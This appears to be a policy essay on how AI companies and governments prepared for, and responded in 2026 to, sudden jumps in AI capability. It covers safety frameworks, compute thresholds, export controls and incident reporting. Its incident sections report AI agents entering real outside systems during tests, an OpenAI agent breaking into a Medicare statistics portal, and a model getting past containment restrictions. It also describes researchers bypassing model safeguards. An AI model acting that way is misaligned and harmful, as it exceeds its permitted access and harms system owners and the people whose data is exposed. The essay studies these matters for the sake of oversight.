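Shah and colleagues accept that less predictable progress needs wider safety margins. Suppose each model generation adds ten points of ability on average, and a company wants at most a 1 percent chance that its next model will pass a danger level before safeguards are ready. If the gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the safeguards must be ready when the current model is about 15 points below the danger level. If the standard deviation is ten points, they must be ready about 33 points below, which is more than three generations of average progress. Shah and colleagues concede that if progress were unpredictable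 enough, adequate protection would cost too much. Crash programmes can handle an occasional surprise, but they are too expensive to use routinely.

*Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a mostly admiring review, calls Google's assumption of continuity "scary as all hell". It argues that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like jumps to people outside the companies, and that Google never specifies how large a jump would break the plan. It accepts that Google should plan mainly for continuity, but wants a simpler plan for a large jump, agreed in advance, that settles who may raise the alarm and what happens next. That seems right, because if a new approach to AI broke the assumption, Shah and colleagues would fundamentally reconsider their strategy but might have to do it in a hurry.

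Still, this is a poor example of complacency, because Shah and colleagues defend their assumption at length and state the conditions under which it fails. They base it partly on the record of smooth progress, but also on the history of other technologies and the number of people already looking for improvements.

### How often companies test, and how much room they leave

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tied testing to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had doubled, and Google whenever it had grown sixfold.

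Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It also planned a sixfold buffer, meaning that if its tests were good enough, a model that passed would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The next test would come by the time effective compute had grown fourfold, when it would still have to grow at least 1.5 times more to reach the danger level. This works however quickly effective compute grows, as long as ability rises smoothly with it.

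In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that one set of tests had not been designed to establish that buffer. The company judged the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and added that it might need numerical predictions later. This is the clearest case of a company accepting a less certain margin because progress had been smooth. But Anthropic also said that its tests weren't good enough to justify a precise buffer, and that the three-month interval had pushed its staff to run frequent tests rather than thorough ones.

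The change matters more if progress speeds up. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, or 3.4-fold in six months, which is within the old buffer. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 11-fold in six months, exceeding the buffer. The 2024 policy still had the fourfold trigger to catch this, but the current policy schedules its regular reports by the calendar.

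| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company assesses danger | In a report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | Before any deployment that could plausibly reach a new danger level, and sometimes during development | Regularly, and whenever a model seems exceptionally better than earlier ones |
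| Buffer before a danger level | No fixed size | No fixed size, but work on safeguards starts once a model seems likely to reach the level | An alert level, set to warn that a model may reach the danger level before the next test |
| If a model passes two levels at once | Protections for each level, but no unconditional promise to pause | The stricter level applies, and development halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards | The company reviews the safety case for both before release |

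The extra analyses matter most in a sudden change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company 30 days to publish one after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. That is quick compared with regulation, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, and the company was already finding such judgments hard. In February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

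OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the firmest rule for a model that skips a level. Models with High capability, which makes existing dangers significantly worse, need safeguards before release. Models with Critical capability, which creates a new kind of danger, also need them during development. OpenAI put off defining the Critical safeguards because it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

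Events in 2026 tested that expectation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical ability at cyberattacks in its unreleased model Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still described the update as future work and wrote that it needed a broader approach than the framework provided. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI had already rated earlier models High, so Astra followed the sequence of levels the company had planned for, but the company had misjudged how much time it had to prepare.

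Anthropic once had a similar sequence of numbered safety levels, and promised to define each one before its models reached the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Its current thresholds can be crossed in any order, which suits a jump better than a fixed sequence does, but the promises attached to them are weaker. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in only a few situations, such as when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. A jump inside Anthropic could produce that situation, but the company would need to know what its rivals were keeping secret.

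### Rules written for a break

Both companies also have a threshold for the feedback loop in AI research. Anthropic's applies if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

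Anthropic's definition compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. That baseline is fixed, so a run of fast years can't raise it, even if people come to regard the faster pace as normal. It is harder to measure whether progress has reached the threshold. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the earlier pace, which is close to the threshold, but plausible values ranged from well below it to well above it. Anthropic has revised its definition twice in 2026 and admits that it has been difficult to apply.

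The early sign of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The late sign is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, four weeks instead of 20), sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made about 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate by the time the late sign was complete. It would therefore have to rely mostly on the early sign for timely warning.

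### Laws that count computation

Lawmakers chose training computation as a threshold partly because a company can estimate it before training a model, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. It was also a reasonable guide to ability while the best models were generally those trained with the most computation. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, recognising that a smaller model might pose a narrow danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York later adopted the 10^26 figure.

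Fixed computation thresholds become outdated even if progress is perfectly smooth. If the computation needed to train a model with a given ability halves every eight months, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the European Union's threshold of 10^25. A law that covered every model with some dangerous ability when it passed could miss most models with that ability a few years later.

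In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates had typically been too high, so regulators who relied on them would have misjudged which models the law covered.

The practical effect in California is smaller than it sounds, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer. It must report serious incidents whatever its revenue, and it must publish a safety framework if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. But it has to publish a report with a new model only if that model is above the threshold. A new company could also reach the frontier without ever crossing the threshold.

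European lawmakers left more room for adjustment. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold as algorithms improve, and can designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk if its abilities justify it. California's technology department must review the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them. Either process could keep up with gradual change, but wouldn't be much use in the first weeks after a jump unless officials already had the evidence and a draft decision ready.

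### Deadlines for bad news, and for second thoughts

AI laws generally require companies to report accidents quickly but give lawmakers much longer to reconsider the rules. The last column below shows how much the longest AI time horizon would grow in each period if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR recently estimated.

| Rule | Time allowed | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
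| New York: report a safety incident | 72 hours | 2% |
| EU: notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold | Two weeks | 9% |
| California: report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 10% |
| California: summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | Usually every three months | 78% |
| California: review the law's definitions | Every year | Tenfold |
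| EU: review the whole AI Act, from 2029 | Every four years | About 10,000-fold |

The last figure shows how much the reviews depend on AI progress slowing down or on somebody changing the rules between reviews. It isn't a forecast, since no trend is certain to last that long.

The short deadlines apply only to incidents, so a company whose newest model is two years ahead of the trend but has harmed nobody may have no incident to report. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what the companies should measure. Regulators could therefore receive prompt reports about minor accidents and still miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

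Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which informs the country's emergency planning, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring per year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. They argue that these rules exclude the unfamiliar, highly uncertain dangers that advanced AI poses.

The two-year horizon is a more serious limit than the likelihood floor. If an official thought an AI emergency had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening next year, that estimate would already be 100 times the floor. But an emergency that the official thought impossible for two years and 10 percent likely in the third would not qualify. Once it qualified, the government would have at most two years to prepare, and the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The floor is a problem mainly because it requires an estimate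 of likelihood, which experts can't agree on.

British officials also classify AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than as a possible emergency in its own right. This classification suits disinformation or a slow loss of jobs, but it gives no department a reason to plan for the first 48 hours of a crisis.

In its main risk assessment, the British government still plans for gradual change, but other British documents consider a sudden one. The government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five possible worlds, including "Slow Burn" and "Take-off". Mengesha and colleagues object that the scenarios don't specify what the government would need to be able to do in each one. In 2026, officials also assessed 23 national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the results.

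### What officials concluded from the record

A few officials have said outright that smooth progress is evidence against a sudden change. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people who feared a rapid takeoff had expected one company's model to improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and effectively disproved.

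Sacks had a point that if several companies stay close together, no single one is likely to gain overwhelming power, and rivals can check one another. But we can learn little from his evidence about a feedback loop that hadn't had time to start. At the time, prominent forecasts of a rapid takeoff put it in 2027 or later, so an uneventful August 2025 was roughly what they predicted too. Close competition also doesn't prevent a jump, because all the companies could automate their research at about the same time.

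The international AI summits shifted their emphasis from safety toward opportunity between 2023 and 2025. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits for intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. France called the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and made investment a central theme. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later under the themes of people, planet and progress.

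Growing complacency doesn't fully explain the changes across the four summits. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because it thought the text didn't adequately address national security. The scientific reports on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley also continued, with a second full edition published just before the New Delhi summit. The hosts also had their own priorities. India, for example, had good reason to care more about who would benefit from AI than about American companies' danger levels.

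### Has the public relaxed?

Polls don't show that steady progress has lulled the public. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023, as people reacted to what must have felt like a jump in AI after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2025, after two calmer years, it was still 50 percent.

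In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, by contrast, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024, and stayed there in 2025. The two results are compatible, since people can notice that AI has done little harm so far and still worry about it. Neither question mentions a sudden change, though, and many respondents were probably thinking about jobs, privacy or misinformation.

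Pollsters have asked the public much less consistently how fast they expect AI to improve, but there are better data on AI researchers. In a 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved up to 2047. Shah and colleagues report that researchers' answers about an intelligence explosion have stayed fairly stable, with a median estimate of a 20 percent chance of explosive progress within two years of machines reaching that level. Recent experience seems to have changed researchers' views about when AI will become very powerful more than their views about whether progress will then be sudden.

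### Would the rules look different without the calm?

Smooth progress may not be why preparation for a sudden jump is weak. There is good evidence for several other reasons governments might have done just as little.

Industry lobbying also affects AI regulation. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, over opposition from Google, Meta, OpenAI and major investors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Whatever his motives, that objection looks stronger after Anthropic's disclosure. Opponents of regulation later set up a political fund with more than $100 million. Companies have a financial reason to resist rules whether or not they expect smooth progress to continue, but a record of smooth progress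 makes their case more persuasive.

Competition explains some of the changes better than calm does. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and American officials regularly cite China as a reason to avoid restrictions. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it weakened its promises in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic expected rapid advances when it made this change, so a belief in steady progress can't explain it. GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about such constraints was better than making promises a company would not keep.

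Understaffing can also leave an institution with weak plans. In 2024, Anthropic's testers couldn't make their assessments both frequent and thorough. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Finally, legislation is slow even when nobody is complacent. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could enforce those rules only from August 2026. Britain's two-year horizon is a general rule for emerging risks, so AI's calm record probably didn't cause it.

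The timing of American laws is also some evidence against the theory that calm makes legislators relax. The months after GPT-5's unremarkable release were quiet, but Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December. Both were milder than SB 1047, but they added duties for AI developers. Biden's executive order on AI ended because a new president took office, not because AI's safety record had improved.

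The case for a causal effect is therefore strongest for companies' technical decisions, such as how often to test and how much margin to leave. Those decisions have more legal force than they seem to, because lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on the companies' frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks, but lets them decide most of the contents. If a company lengthens the testing interval in its framework after several uneventful years, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and is then legally bound to the longer interval.

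## How did institutions respond to the jumps and incidents of 2026?

Governments and AI companies got a partial test of their plans in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyberattack ability, and several companies' AI agents broke into other people's computer systems. Some institutions already had plans for such events, and others had to devise them.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

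On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that the company gave the model to a new consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. The members could then look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar tool. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified and reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

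Anthropic had part of a plan. It already tested its models for dangerous abilities, and companies had been releasing models in stages since GPT-2. But Anthropic set up the consortium for this model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for a model it wasn't selling.

The American government had less power to respond. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The companies took part voluntarily, so officials could learn from the tests that a model was dangerous, but the tests gave them no power to delay its release.

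### An executive order on early access

The White House took eight weeks to respond. In late May, it invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order and then abruptly postponed the signing, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change shortened the government's early look at a new model from up to 90 days to up to 30.

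The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to covered models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

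This threshold has an advantage over the ones in California and Europe because it depends on what a model can do rather than how much computation was used to train it. A model trained with little computation could therefore still qualify. But the tests cover only cyberattacks, so a sudden advance in biology or automated AI research would not make a model qualify.

The order also ruled out any mandatory licence for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created one unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorised it.

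### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Officials faced an emergency ten days later, before the framework was finished. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

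On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

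The department had used export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

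Both were hard to justify. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

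People also disagreed about whether the danger was real. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government had not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence.

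On 26 June, the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and quicker warnings about ways around its safeguards.

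Earlier access alone might not have prevented the crisis. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release. Anthropic had said publicly that someone would probably find ways around them. But nobody had agreed on how serious a bypass had to be before a government should act.

Anthropic began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. For example, a bypass that worked every time but gave an attacker only what a free program already offers would score low on the first measure. The idea is sensible, but the companies drafting the standard would also benefit from a lenient one,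 so officials need their own view of how strict it should be.

Former officials and commentators criticised how the government had acted. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, was pleased that the department had lifted the restrictions but warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and argues that it used export law for a purpose Congress hadn't intended.

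### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody could read

The American government handled the next major model differently. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 organisations the first version on 26 June.

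OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the restricted release as a short-term step while the company and the government worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI did not want restricted releases to become the norm, because they kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. Officials approved a broad release on 8 July.

The 2 June order had at least outlined this arrangement, with early access for the government and a first release to trusted partners, but the agencies had not yet worked out the details. The request did less damage than the action against Fable 5, because OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for a new product, while Anthropic's customers lost one they were already using.

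Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the White House would not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary only in name, because every company saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank criticises the administration but accepts that another government might have acted against Mythos in the same way. It worries more that a president could use secret rules to favour a friendly company or a political party. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review.

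The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The government has a reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them. There seems to be much less reason to keep the procedure secret, and a company planning a release needs to know who decides, how long they have and how it can appeal.

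Some people in the industry began to miss President Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### AI agents in other people's systems

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models paid too little attention to signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

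The companies' procedures for containing tests had failed. In July, OpenAI's long-running model had already got past restrictions that stopped its predecessors. In October, Anthropic responded to further cases by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). This is cautious, but it makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers use the models.

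The best-documented case happened in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

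| Stage | Dates in Australia | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's record to its email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI discovered the break-in only because a separate July incident involving the AI software company Hugging Face led it to review billions of earlier runs. It then emailed a public inbox for security tips. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that staff checked the inbox once a day. Earlier in September, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

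Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the case in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the case strengthened the government's plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

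Australia had a plan for receiving ordinary security tips, but apparently no special channel for an AI company to report that its own agent had broken in. Such a channel would have helped only a little, since the government accounted for just nine of the 92 days. A legal deadline that started when the company discovered an incident could have removed most of the 29-day delay. Neither measure would have shortened the longest delay, which ended only when OpenAI looked back through its records. Shortening that delay requires a company to monitor its agents closely enough to notice a break-in when it happens.

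### Europe's new powers and the White House accord

The European Union was better prepared, at least in law. On 2 August, three days after Anthropic's first disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Next Web explained that month that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would not have had these powers if the same incidents had happened a year earlier.

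By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they tested and contained their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The law may not apply to the incidents, though. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web. European lawmakers had planned for dangerous products, but the harm in these cases came from work inside the companies.

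On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on "super intelligence", the US administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

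The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December to set up its own safety-monitoring team and find an outside auditor to monitor safety as well. There is no penalty for missing the deadline. The companies also set January dates for internal-control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

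The companies must therefore hire their auditors before agreeing on the minimum standards those auditors would presumably check. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has little power to insist on changes without a fixed standard to apply, though the order may not matter much if the auditors help write the standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

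### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and its alignment work. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

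Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The delay also seems to go beyond what Anthropic's safety policy requires. A company can therefore slow down without a disaster or a legal order, but nothing obliges it to do so again.

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue during the delay. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it measures only the time gained. Six weeks of concentrated work on security could be worth far more than three days of delay, especially if it prevented someone from stealing a model.

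### Improvisation or quick learning?

One reading of these events is that years of calm left governments to improvise with tools made for other purposes. American officials used export rules to withdraw an AI model, and an Australian agency learned of an AI agent's break-in through an inbox for public tips. Anthropic's announcement in April gave the American government nine weeks before a model of similar ability reached the public, but the government took about 17 weeks to finish its framework. This fits the fourth step of the claim, that preparation takes longer than the warning lasts.

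But the improvisation had other causes too. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, so presidents of both parties relied on old ones. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Trump administration had promised fewer rules for AI developers, partly to compete with China. It had also been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company motivated the order of 12 June.

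The earlier calm better explains why there was no agreed standard for bypassed safeguards. Companies had known for years that users could get around their models' safeguards, but before 2026 this seldom gave anyone a dangerous new ability, so there was little pressure to agree on a threshold for a serious bypass.

People who believe in gradual progress can read the same events as a success. The shocks were survivable, and institutions acted within months.

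| Event | Later response | Time between them | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | Executive order on early access | 8 weeks | No |
| Fable 5 released, 9 June | Export controls | 3 days | Yes, but disputed in court |
| Anthropic's first disclosure, 30 July | White House accord | 9 weeks | No |
| Anthropic's first disclosure, 30 July | European Commission's questions | About 11 weeks | Backed by powers to investigate and fine |
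| OpenAI's email to Australia, 10 September | Planned AI safety law | At least 16 weeks | Yes, if parliament passes it |

The sequence doesn't prove that each event caused the response beside it. The link is clearest for the executive order and the export controls. The accord might have happened without the break-ins, since it also suited companies that wanted to avoid stricter rules.

Institutions learned some things quickly. Within two weeks of forcing Anthropic to withdraw a public model, American officials were asking OpenAI for a limited release instead. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because another incident had made it check its records. Supporters of gradual progress expect people to learn lessons like these while the stakes are fairly low.

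Most of the quick responses were voluntary, and the export controls rested on a doubtful reading of the law. Only the European Commission could respond quickly using binding powers from a law written for AI, and lawmakers had begun work on that law in 2021. Europe's speed in 2026 was therefore due more to earlier preparation than to learning from the shock.

The year was also an easy test of whether governments would notice a jump. Anthropic chose to announce Mythos Preview, and the companies reported most of the break-ins themselves. If a company had kept such a model for its own research, officials might not have had even nine weeks' warning. The advance in cyberattack ability was equivalent to months of progress rather than years, and none of the incidents was a catastrophe. Nobody knows how the same agencies would cope if they were arguing about which law applied while hospitals and power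 stations were failing.

We also can't tell from a single year what would have happened after a rougher decade. An earlier disaster might have left the United States with a clear law on withdrawing dangerous models, or with an even more intense race against China. The next quiet period may provide better evidence about the two readings. Demand for flood insurance faded within three years of Hurricane Katrina. If the audits, Australia's law and the American framework last longer than that without another shock, the case for gradual learning will be much stronger.

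## How can institutions prepare for a break they cannot date?

Seismologists can't say when the next large earthquake will hit Tokyo, but they know roughly how often large ones have hit before. An agency preparing for a jump in AI has neither a date nor a frequency. It can still work out what it would need to do when the jump happened, and how much of that it could improvise.

### Planning without the odds

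Most governments score each risk for likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest-scoring risks first. Mengesha and colleagues call this "predict-then-act". It works for river floods, which happen often enough for officials to estimate the odds, but it works badly for AI because experts' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ enormously.

Planning under deep uncertainty starts from the possible actions. Planners check how each action would turn out in many futures and prefer actions that do tolerably well in most. They also agree on signs that would make them change the plan. American defence planners and Dutch flood authorities already work this way.

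Suppose a government can afford one of three programmes. The figures are invented, and show how much harm each programme would prevent.

| Programme | If AI progress stays gradual | If AI progress jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Protections designed for today's models | 10 | 2 |
| A team that deals only with a jump | 0 | 30 |
| A general team that tests models, traces attacks and restores services | 8 | 22 |

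An official who ranks the programmes by expected benefit needs to estimate the chance of a jump. Today's protections are the best choice if that chance is below 9 percent, the general team is best between 9 and 50 percent, and the jump-only team is best above that. Two experts who put the chance at 10 and 45 percent should therefore both choose the general team, even if they never agree on a forecast. A planner who won't name any probability can compare regrets, meaning how far each choice falls short of the best one in each possible future. The general team has the smallest maximum regret, at 8, compared with 10 for the jump-only team and 28 for today's protections.

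This still involves guesswork, because somebody has to estimate the numbers in the table. But an agency can test whether its team can restore a hospital's records, which it can't do with a forecast of a jump.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to choose which scenarios to plan for. Defence planners write plans for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also often can't choose which crises they face. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset the foreign policy an American president had intended to follow.

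### A trial of capability planning

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a small trial of this approach for AI crises. They first built a library of about 28 scenarios covering four dangers: loss of control over an AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting only the crises that came to mind, they divided each danger using three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, they asked whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible and whether AI had begun improving itself. The team looked for scenarios to cover all eight combinations of answers for each danger.

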